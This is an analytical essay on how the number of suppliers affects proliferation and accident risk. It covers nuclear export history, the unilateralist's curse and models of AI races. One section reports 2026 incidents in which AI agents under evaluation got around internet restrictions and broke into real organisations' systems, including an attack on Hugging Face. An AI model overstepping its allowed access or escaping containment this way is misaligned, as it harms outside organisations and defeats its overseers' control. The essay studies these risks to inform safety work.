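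In the nuclear trade, "safeguards" means that the buyer keeps accounts of its nuclear material and lets inspectors check that none is missing. Since 1957 the inspectors have mostly come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Some agreements cover only the plant being sold, while "full-scope" safeguards cover every nuclear plant in the country, including those it built itself. A seller can also ask for the used fuel back. Buyers tend to dislike these conditions, so a seller can offer to relax them to win the contract.

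### Gheorghe's theory

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues that how much suppliers concede depends on how many there are and on whether the great powers restrain them. With more suppliers, each has a smaller chance of winning a contract, so each has to offer more. It may relax its conditions or cut its price, which leaves the buyer with more money for a weapons programme. The buyer doesn't have to mention the rivals, since every seller knows they exist. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer who makes four out of ten suppliers compete at a time can choose among 210 groups of bidders. That number overstates the pressure, because a seller in any group still faces only three rivals.

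The great powers generally want to stop the spread of the bomb, so Gheorghe calls them "thwarters". Their best tool is a supplier cartel, whose members agree not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants and to require the same inspections on everything else they sell. Buyers then gain nothing on these points by switching between members. A single dominant power can organise a cartel most easily. Two powers can manage it if they get along well enough, but bitter rivals have reasons to undermine each other. Agreement is harder still among several great powers.

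A small calculation with invented numbers shows why even a seller who cares about the harm might give way. Suppose a sale is worth 10 to the seller, and that selling on loose conditions does harm worth 30, which the seller counts in full whoever makes the sale. Giving way is worth 10 − 30 = −20. If the seller insists on strict conditions, the buyer accepts them unless some rival will sell on loose ones. Let *p* be the chance that one will. Insisting is then worth

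*10(1 − p) − 30p*,

which is better than −20 as long as *p* is below 75%. If each rival is independently 30% likely to sell on loose conditions, three rivals make *p* 66% and the seller insists. A fourth raises it to 76% and the seller gives way. The buyer benefits if *p* looks higher than it is, so it has every reason to exaggerate its other offers. A working cartel pushes *p* towards zero.

To test the theory, Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants.

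| Period | Great powers | Supplier cartel | Countries that got the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | None that worked | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, on better terms | Nuclear Suppliers Group | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | Stronger Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1 |

The pattern fits the theory, but the first row overstates the support for it. The United States and the Soviet Union built their bombs before there was a nuclear market, and Britain tested its first in 1952, when the market was only beginning. Excluding these three leaves four countries in the 22 years from 1953 to 1974, or one every five and a half years, against one every eight years in the next period. Counts this small are weak evidence. Gheorghe's other figures are more persuasive. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants dropped steeply after 1975. In the late 1970s, twelve countries wanted the bomb or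 the means to build one quickly, but by 2014 only Saudi Arabia was still trying.

### India bargains with everyone

India set up an atomic energy commission in 1948 under the physicist Homi Bhabha. In 1951, after joint studies, France agreed to help India build a research reactor under French control. India told other Western suppliers that two more foreign governments were likely to join the project, but didn't name them. A British official worried that his country was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans", Gheorghe reports. In 1955 Britain handed over the designs for a better reactor and gave India more control over it. That July, while the United States was arranging to supply another reactor, Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow. Afterwards the Indians would neither confirm nor deny that they had made a deal there.

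The Canadian sale shows most clearly how the conditions disappeared. *Nuclear Supply Dynamics* (Choi 2012), a doctoral dissertation, reconstructs it from earlier histories. In 1955 Canada offered India CIRUS, a research reactor well suited to making plutonium. That October Canada asked India to send back the used fuel. Bhabha and the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, treated the request as an insult to Indian sovereignty. Bhabha proposed that the agreement not mention the fuel, and Canada's foreign minister, Lester Pearson, accepted. The agreement of April 1956 committed India only to use the reactor and its products for peaceful purposes. Canada could inspect the reactor if it ran on Canadian fuel, but India was expected to make its own. A senior Canadian official, Jules Léger, reasoned that India would get a reactor from someone and produce the plutonium anyway.

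The United States supplied the heavy water that the reactor needed to run. Washington at first asked for safeguards, which Bhabha called insulting too. The head of the US Atomic Energy Commission advised President Eisenhower to relax them. Canadian officials expected the IAEA, which didn't yet exist, to deal with the fuel, while American officials regarded the reactor as Canada's responsibility. After India's test in 1974, one American official called it "a Canadian problem, not ours".

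Canada had two more chances to tighten its terms. In the early 1960s India wanted a Canadian power reactor, and some officials in Ottawa proposed to sell it only if India also put CIRUS under international inspection. The state-owned reactor company, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, objected because it was competing with General Electric, and Canada dropped the demand. A Canadian negotiator recalled his commercial colleagues arguing that if Canada refused, the Indians would "get it elsewhere". In 1966 India asked for credit to buy a second power reactor. Paul Martin, by then Canada's foreign minister, wanted to use the loan to get stricter safeguards. India pointed out that it could buy from France, and the Canadian cabinet approved the sale on the old terms.

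India separated its first plutonium in 1964 at a plant for which an American firm had supplied designs. Gheorghe considers this American technology essential, while the political scientist Matthew Kroenig thinks the Indians worked out the sensitive parts themselves from declassified papers. In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from CIRUS.

Competition from other sellers was only part of the reason for these concessions. Canada and the United States also wanted India, the world's largest democracy, on their side in the Cold War. Canadian officials disagreed about how hard to push India, so a different government in Ottawa might have refused the concessions despite the same competition.

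Choi also looked at a case with almost no competition, and it went badly too. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union supplied North Korea with a research reactor without safeguards. North Korea was a small market, and no other supplier took much interest in it. Moscow paid little attention to what North Korea might do with the technology. Choi concludes that suppliers are most careful under moderate competition, when they watch one another without being desperate for the contract. This conclusion rests on one case for each level of competition, and the cases also differ in how much the suppliers valued the buyer. Still, the North Korean case shows that a lone supplier won't necessarily be careful.

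### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India's test showed that a country could get most of the way to a bomb by buying civil technology. Meanwhile, China, Italy, Pakistan, South Africa and West Germany had become sellers, and France was hoping to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Iran, Pakistan and South Korea. *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel*, in *Foreign Policy*, described exporters undercutting one another's safeguards and argued for a cartel to control sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. It acknowledged that buyers might respond by developing the technology themselves.

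In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union brought the main suppliers together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France and West Germany resisted but joined under pressure from both superpowers. The group's guidelines of January 1976 asked members not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries without them, and required IAEA inspections of any they did sell. Members could still compete to sell reactors if the sales included safeguards.

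The change affected South Korea almost immediately. In 1969 President Nixon had told American allies to do more for their own defence, which alarmed the South Korean president, Park Chung-hee. His government set out to buy heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. American intelligence estimated that South Korea could have a bomb within ten years.

The United States first tried to win South Korea over by proposing a reprocessing centre that several countries would share. The South Koreans welcomed the idea, Gheorghe reports, because they hoped it would give them one more supplier to play off against the others. The United States then turned to the suppliers. France agreed to withdraw its offer if it received compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French plant. The United States also threatened to stop funding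 the reactors it had already sold to South Korea and to end all nuclear trade. By January 1976 the South Koreans were backing down, and they cancelled the French deal that year.

Gheorghe treats this as a success for the cartel, but most of the pressure came in 1975, before the group had any guidelines, and the United States applied much of it directly to an ally that relied on American troops. The case supports the idea that blocking a sale is easier when only a few suppliers could make it, since Washington had to win over just two governments. It is weaker evidence of what the group's rules would have achieved without that pressure.

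The rules also left gaps. In 1978 France sold Romania "hot cells", shielded chambers for handling used fuel, at a lower price and with lighter inspections than an American firm had offered. Romania later used them to extract plutonium. After the Gulf War of 1991 revealed a secret Iraqi weapons programme, the United States persuaded the group to require full-scope safeguards for new sales and to add more equipment to its control list. Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa eventually joined. Pakistan stayed outside, and that one supplier was enough for enrichment technology to reach both North Korea and Iran.

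The United States, the strongest member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has also loosened the rules. In 2008 it persuaded the group to exempt India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards, although India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States had no equal at the time, and according to Gheorghe that is when a cartel should be strongest. It wanted India as a strategic partner and a customer, much as it had in the 1950s.

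### Did the number of suppliers matter?

Sales of dangerous technology fell after 1975 even though there were more sellers than ever. In *Article Review 136*, a review of Gheorghe's work, Early (2020) offers two explanations that don't depend on relations between the great powers. One is that treaties and norms against proliferation gradually grew stronger. The other is that suppliers learned from experience. The United States actively promoted civil nuclear technology abroad in the 1950s, but it and other suppliers saw from India's 1974 test that such exports could help a country make a nuclear explosive.

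In the calculation above, learning raises the seller's estimate of the harm. If the estimate rises from 30 to 90, the seller insists on strict conditions until *p* reaches 90%, so it keeps them when it has six rivals and drops them only when it has seven. On Early's explanation, then, the number of suppliers still matters, but a given number does less damage once the sellers understand what they are selling. The explanation is also incomplete. France still wanted to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant after India's test and needed compensation to give it up. The test seems to have alarmed the United States more than France, and it took a joint effort to restrain the more eager sellers.

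Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb* challenges the theory more directly. He studied sensitive assistance, meaning help with enrichment, reprocessing or the bomb itself, and found that suppliers' strategic positions explained it better than their economic circumstances did. Countries are more likely to give this help when they share an enemy with the recipient, and less likely when they are powerful enough to intervene in the recipient's region, because a nuclear-armed country there would limit their freedom of action. France helped Israel in the 1950s, when both regarded Egypt as an enemy, and China helped Pakistan against India. *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* also notes that some states supply sensitive technology to help a rival's enemy get the bomb.

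On Kroenig's account, a supplier that shares an enemy with the buyer sees the buyer's getting the bomb as a benefit, so it would help even if it had no competitors. Anyone assessing the danger would then have to ask whether any supplier shares an enemy with the buyer, which is still more likely when there are more suppliers. Kroenig's finding is compatible with much of Gheorghe's evidence, because her best examples of bargaining concern reactors and inspection terms, which his definition of sensitive assistance leaves out. The French offer to South Korea fits his account less well, because France had no obvious enemy in common with South Korea and accepted compensation for the lost sale, as a commercial seller would.

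A further objection is that civil nuclear technology may have little effect on proliferation. Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons or, if they did pursue them, to succeed. Miller accepts that these programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but thinks two political effects offset this. An energy programme attracts foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, who may discover a secret weapons effort. It also gives the country more to lose from sanctions, since its power stations may depend on foreign suppliers.

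If Miller is right, extra sellers of ordinary power reactors add little risk, and what matters is how many countries will sell enrichment and reprocessing plants. But his second restraint works only if the buyer can't easily replace the supplier. When Washington asked India to accept full-scope safeguards in return for more fuel for two American-built reactors, India switched to French fuel in 1982. Miller also credits the restraints largely to governments that feared civil programmes would lead to bombs and acted to prevent it. His result therefore doesn't show what would have happened if suppliers had imposed no conditions.

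### The Saudi deal of 2026

The United States has lost the market position it had when it pressured South Korea. According to *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*, American companies supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors on which work had begun since 2000, while Russia and China supplied 19. An American threat to stop all nuclear trade has less effect on a customer that can buy everything elsewhere. By 2019 the Nuclear Suppliers Group was deadlocked over whether to admit India and Pakistan, and China was selling reactors to Pakistan despite the group's rule against such sales. Gheorghe expected the return of several rival great powers to revive the conditions of the 1950s, and repeated the warning in a later book, *Market of Doom*.

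She wrote in 2019 that if the United States insisted on strict terms with Saudi Arabia, for example, the Saudis could turn to China, and Washington would then probably soften its demands. On 22 July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear agreement that allows the Saudis to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel. The United Arab Emirates had given up both in its 2009 agreement with the United States. The Saudi agreement also leaves out the Additional Protocol, under which the IAEA can carry out snap inspections. Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) notes that the Saudis had long said they could go to China or Russia instead. The deal is meant to keep foreign competitors out, according to i24NEWS's *Trump approves deal with Saudi Arabia allowing them to enrich uranium*.

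Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the United States would make any agreement that risked proliferation. But Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told Africanews (*US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement*, 2026) that Washington was no longer asking for the highest safeguards available and was willing, at least in theory, to transfer highly sensitive technology with less oversight than usual.

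The agreement matches Gheorghe's forecast from seven years earlier and is the best evidence for her theory since the original article, but it also fits other explanations. The United States was at war with Iran when the two countries signed, and Saudi Arabia also regards Iran as an enemy, so Kroenig's account would predict something similar. President Biden faced the same Chinese and Russian competition, and his plan included the Additional Protocol. He got no agreement, but the Saudis don't seem to have bought reactors from China or Russia in the meantime. Their threat to do so may have been weaker than it sounded.

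AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reported on 3 December that the agreement was likely to take effect later that month, though the next Congress could still make it hard to carry out. Any enrichment plant would come only after a joint study and could take many years to build.

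## Many suppliers, many separate decisions and accidents

A supplier can do harm even without a malicious buyer, such as a burglar who wants a key or a state that wants plutonium. A virus can escape from a laboratory, and an AI system can break into somebody else's computers during a test, before its developer has sold it to anyone. A well-meaning company can also release a product it mistakenly believes is safe. In all these cases, another supplier means another chance for something to go wrong.

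### The chance that at least one supplier fails

Let *p* be the probability that a supplier has a serious accident in a given year. It then gets through the year safely with probability *1 − p*. If accidents at different suppliers are independent, all *n* suppliers get through safely with probability *(1 − p)ⁿ*, and the chance of at least one accident is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1% for one supplier, 4.9% for five and 9.6% for ten. The tenth supplier adds 0.9 of a percentage point, nearly as much as the first, whereas the fourth key shop in the earlier example added nothing. Over ten years, ten such suppliers have a 63% chance of at least one accident.

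The formula keeps *p* fixed as the number of suppliers grows, which is right only if each new supplier adds its own dangerous activity. If accidents happen in proportion to the number of risky experiments, ten laboratories that each do a tenth of the work are together as dangerous as one that does it all. AI companies mostly duplicate one another's work, because each trains and tests its own models, so a fixed *p* seems reasonable for them. *p* may even rise with the number of suppliers if companies take more risks because of their rivals.

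The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Companies in the same industry hire the same contractors, run the same software and copy one another's methods, so a single mistake can affect several of them. Suppose that half of each supplier's 1% comes from a shared cause that hits everyone at once, and the other half from causes of its own. Nobody has an accident only if the shared cause doesn't strike and none of the separate ones does either, so the chance of at least one accident becomes

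*1 − (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.005)ⁿ*.

| Suppliers | All causes separate | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 22.6% | 1.0% |

Shared causes of failure hardly change the expected number of accidents, even though they seem to make the industry safer. With ten suppliers, it is about one every ten years in all three columns. Shared causes do make accidents more likely to happen together. The chance that all ten suppliers fail in the same year is negligible if all causes are separate, but about 1 in 200 if half the risk is shared. This clustering is an advantage when the first accident would cause nearly all the harm, as with an escaped pandemic virus, and a disadvantage when society could cope with one failed supplier but not with ten at once.

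### AI agents that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, repeatedly got into real systems while their developers or outside testers were evaluating them. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all acknowledged such incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. If each company independently had a 1% chance of such an incident in a given year, the chance of all four having one in the same year would be 1 in 100 million. So either such incidents are far more likely than 1%, or they have common causes, and the evidence suggests both.

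OpenAI's most serious incident, the July attack on Hugging Face, was its own failure. About 700 agents took part after getting around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI has conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have prompted an earlier response. By late September it had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them.

The other three developers blamed misconfigured test environments with live internet access. Much of this goes back to one contractor, Irregular, a startup that evaluates models for several leading developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. According to CyberScoop, Irregular said it had "unintentionally" given the models internet access. The OpenAI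 incident in these tests was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner. A wider search found a fourth incident, and all four had happened in tests built by that partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore described them as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent failures.

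The companies also used similar methods. The models had to break into a practice system, and Anthropic says testers normally run such exercises without the released product's safeguards. When a practice environment had a real internet connection, little stopped a model from attacking a real target. In one OpenAI test, the target's invented name happened to match a real website, and the model attacked that site by mistake, according to OpenAI's account as quoted by Willison (2026).

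Another case had a different cause. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged.

The four developers' failures had perhaps three or four causes, but one of them, Irregular's mistake, accounts for incidents at three of the developers. Each extra developer still added risk. One faulty test environment was enough to create the danger, but every additional client sent another model through it, and each model could find new victims. In the calculation above, a shared cause lowers the chance of at least one accident but not the expected number of accidents.

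Four is also only a minimum. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* reports that Anthropic's breaches went back at least to April, but nobody noticed them until the company audited its tests after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told the reporters that Anthropic had found the hacks because it started looking. Developers who haven't looked may have had similar incidents. The reported damage was limited, however. The incidents are good evidence that developers lose control of their tests fairly often, but much weaker evidence about the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

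One advantage of a shared contractor is that fixing its mistakes protects all its clients. Anthropic now requires outside testers to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. An investigator with access to several companies can spot causes their incidents share, though anything its methods miss will go unnoticed at all of them.

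### The unilateralist's curse

Companies also cause harm through decisions they make carefully and in good faith. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have imported wild rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everybody, any of whom can take a step that affects them all. Each person independently estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and takes it if so. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably see that, but the larger the group, the likelier it is that someone badly overestimates the step's value and takes it, which decides the matter for everyone.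 Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overrated the prize.

In their model, the step has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and the errors follow the usual bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose *V* is −1, so the step is harmful by exactly one standard error. A supplier releases the product only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The accident formula then gives the chance that at least one of *n* suppliers releases it:

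*1 − 0.84ⁿ*.

The chance is 58% with five suppliers and 82% with ten. No supplier in this example is greedy, careless or biased towards release.

The curse is much weaker when the harm is obvious. If the true value is two standard errors below zero, the chance that at least one of ten suppliers goes ahead is 21%, and at three standard errors it is about 1%. The strength of the curse therefore depends on how large the harm is relative to the suppliers' uncertainty. Judging how a new AI model or pathogen study might lead to a catastrophe is far more uncertain than judging most products. If the harm stays the same but the typical error triples, a true value three standard errors below zero becomes only one standard error below, and the chance rises from about 1% to 82%.

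Having many independent suppliers helps when a release is beneficial. When the true value is one standard error above zero, a lone supplier wrongly holds the product back 16% of the time, but at least one of five will almost certainly release it. In this model, whether extra suppliers do more harm than good depends on how many proposed releases are bad and how bad they are.

The model fits best when a single release makes the capability permanently available to everyone, as when someone publishes the recipe for a dangerous pathogen or the weights of an AI model. It fits less well when a company offers a model through its own website, because the company can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

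### How people behave in experiments

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people fall into this trap, using eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847 more. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to imagined situations. In others, members of the public played games for money. Everyone in a group wanted the same outcome but had different information about how to get it, and any member could impose a decision on the rest.

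People imposed the decision too often. They tended to act whenever their own information made acting look even slightly better than not acting, although others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes stopped them from doing something that looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, except when only a few people could impose the decision and they knew the stakes were high. Fear of responsibility then reduced the excess. This suggests a further reason to prefer few suppliers of dangerous products, if those few understand what could go wrong.

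Baldava's *Unilateralist* rebuilds one of the games as a computer simulation, with behaviour fitted to the experimental data. One of two boxes, A and B, contains a prize. Each player gets a private hint about which box to choose and knows how reliable the hint is, from 51% to 100%. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on box B. In the fitted data, players in a group of three insist on B when their hint for it is, on average, at least 76% reliable, which is close to the best threshold of about 75%. With 40 players the best threshold rises to about 96%, but real players would raise theirs only to about 77%.

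That mistake makes wrong openings much more common. If all 40 players act on any hint that is at least 77% reliable, they wrongly open box B in about 90% of the rounds when the prize is in A. If they wait for hints that are at least 97% reliable, the figure is about 5%. Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar makes players only about four points more cautious. These figures rest on Baldava's approximations, and small prizes may not show how a company would treat a decision worth billions. But companies, unlike the players, expect to profit from a release, so the experiments could well understate the problem.

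### What careful suppliers would do

A sensible bidder avoids the winner's curse by bidding less than the prize seems to be worth, and suppliers can similarly require a margin of estimated benefit before releasing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four suppliers should release only when its estimate of the release's value is at least one standard error above zero, assuming that proposed releases are as likely to be good as bad and vary in value about as much as the estimates err. In the example above, this cuts the chance of the harmful release from about 50% to 9%, while an equally beneficial release still happens 94% of the time.

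A simpler test makes this reasoning easier to follow. Suppose a release is as likely to be good as bad, and each of five companies runs its own test, which gives the right answer 75% of the time. One company gets a favourable result. Its choice matters only if none of the other four releases the product. If they all follow their own tests, that means all four got unfavourable results. With one favourable result and four unfavourable ones, the chance that the release is good is only 1 in 28, so the company should hold back.

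But if every company reasons like this, nobody releases anything, and the fact that the others haven't released is no longer evidence about their results. A favourable test is then a good reason to release again. The reasoning is consistent only if each company with a favourable result releases some of the time. With fifteen companies, that is about 15% of the time. The table compares the chance that somebody releases a harmful product with the chance under a majority vote on the test results.

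| Suppliers | Each follows its own test | Each allows for the others | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 58% | 44% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 43% | 10% |
| 15 | 99% | 43% | 2% |

If suppliers reason this way, the number of suppliers stops mattering after the first few. The curse therefore depends on suppliers taking their own judgement at face value, and isn't an inevitable result of having many of them. Even so, fifteen perfectly rational suppliers who can't talk to each other do far worse than fifteen who vote, and worse than one deciding alone.

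In practice, companies can't do the calculation well. They would need to know how many others could make the same release and how good their tests are, and rivals keep both secret. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people reason so carefully, and the experiments support them, since players hardly adjusted to group size.

### When acting alone turns out well

Many people in history were right to ignore the majority. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a false warning of an American missile attack, and Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It argues that tribal loyalty, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, so a rule against acting alone would add one more obstacle to progress. It also claims that where caution is necessary,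 as with weapons technology, people already understand the dangers and well-meaning loners are a minor factor.

Some of these examples don't illustrate the curse, which concerns people who share a goal and disagree about the facts. Schindler and Tubman were defying people whose goals were monstrous. A reader commenting under the essay makes the same objection to another common example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked them were involved in what the papers exposed.

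The general argument is harder to answer, and Bostrom and colleagues partly accept it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing. They offered two explanations for a good historical record. Humanity may have been lucky, in effect winning one long bet on science, in which case it should still be more careful from now on. Or the curse may have offset excessive deference to authority, in which case removing only the curse could make things worse.

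Which explanation is right matters less for dangerous products than for science as a whole, because the second explanation depends on a strong force that holds people back, and companies that sell such products have investors and customers who reward them for releasing. Well-meaning people acting alone are also more than a minor factor in at least some dangerous fields. Lewis and colleagues cite the team that synthesised the horsepox virus and published its genome, when other researchers might have refrained because of the biosecurity risk.

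Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. A scientist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Many entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people rightly consider worthless, and society gains from the few that succeed. In both cases, others can still reject the idea after the first optimist acts on it. Armstrong thinks the curse is dangerous where no later check exists, which he expects for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He places future AI in all three groups.

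By this test, what happens after a release matters most. If a regulator reviews every product before it reaches the public, having ten optimistic companies only adds to the regulator's workload. But when a release is final, the most optimistic company's decision in effect applies to everyone.

### When a group decision helps

A group can lift the curse by not leaving the decision to its most optimistic member. The five suppliers would release a harmful product 58% of the time if each decided separately. If one member chosen at random decides for all of them, the chance drops to 16%, the same as for a single supplier. If they decide by majority vote, it drops to 3%, because at least three of them would have to make the same mistake.

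Bostrom and colleagues give the example of American biologists who agreed in 1974 to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

A vote works less well if the voters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half the variance of each estimate comes from evidence that all five suppliers rely on, such as the same flawed safety test. The chance that at least one supplier releases the harmful product then falls from 58% to about 41%, because they disagree less, but the chance that a majority favours release rises from 3% to about 11%. Outside reviewers with their own evidence would help more than another company using the same test.

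If every supplier has to agree to a release, the most pessimistic one decides, and the curse works in reverse, so a good release can be blocked. A release whose true value is one standard error above zero would be approved by all five suppliers only 42% of the time. Similarly, if a shared safety rule needs unanimous consent, a single supplier who underrates the rule's value can block it.

Companies that thought a capability too dangerous may never have learned to build it, so a vote among those able to release it would leave out many of the doubters. A vote also achieves nothing if one supplier intends to go ahead regardless. The 2013 paper adds that a norm of acting together can strengthen groups that society would prefer to see divided, such as criminal cartels. So a vote among AI companies that all profit from a release might be a poor guide to the public interest, even if each company's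 estimate is honest. National laws can settle whether a release is allowed within a country, but when governments disagree, the one that thinks most highly of a product is the most likely to allow it.

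## Racing between suppliers

The accident formula and the unilateralist's curse both treat a new supplier as one more chance for something to go wrong, and assume that the existing suppliers stay as careful as before. But a new rival can also lead them to spend less on safety or release products sooner, in which case its arrival raises total risk by more than the danger it creates itself. Economists and philosophers have built several models of such races, most of them about AI. Their results differ on some important points, mainly because their assumptions differ about what companies can observe and whether they can respond to one another.

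### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a well-known early model in which *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

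A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *µ* determines how much skill matters. When *µ* is small, the teams are almost equally skilled, and the team that skimps most on safety wins. When *µ* is 10, dropping all precautions helps a team only as much as extra skill equal to a tenth of the full range.

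Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, but only if that team wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time. Teams stop cutting when *se/µ* = 1/*n*, so

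*s = µ/(en)*,

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Below full safety, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, because a team with many rivals is unlikely to be the one whose carelessness matters.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when enmity is 1:

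| Teams | Range of skill (*µ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More knowledge never lowers the risk of disaster in this table. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. At enmity 1, its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up, because the runner-up could then overtake it only by dropping all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. A leader that knows its lead is narrow therefore takes large risks, and the lead is usually narrower when more teams fall within the same capability range.

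Extra teams reduce the risk in one case, when *µ* is large and each team knows only its own capability. Capable teams then expect to win and stay careful, so only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against four others. Armstrong and colleagues think that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, because the new teams would have to remain unaware of each other's capabilities. They generally recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them.

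### How fast to go when the danger is shared

In that model, each team decides once how careful to be, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), companies instead choose how fast to develop, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all.

Each lab uses a share of its own compute (chips and data centres) for research that makes its models more capable, 5% for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. The lab's research takes it through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab reaches each dangerous stage better prepared but also spends longer there. The surviving labs each keep a business of some value, and one of them also wins a commercial prize. A lab that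 arrives early is more likely to win it.

Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ, where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant. Let *V* be the hazard removed when every lab delays one more month.

Suppose one of *N* labs considers arriving a month earlier. Its research accounts for 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so arriving earlier adds *V/N* to the danger each lab faces. The *N* labs together bear *V*, but the lab counts only its own *V/N*.

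The month also brings two gains. The lab gets its payoff sooner, which is worth *r*, the monthly discount rate. Its odds of winning the prize also improve, which is worth *κ*(*N* − 1)*π/N*. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(*κ*), so *κ* measures how much a head start helps, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The factor (*N* − 1)/*N* is the chance that a rival would otherwise have won, and it is included because a lab can only take the prize from its rivals.

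The lab speeds up until the cost equals the gains. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π*.

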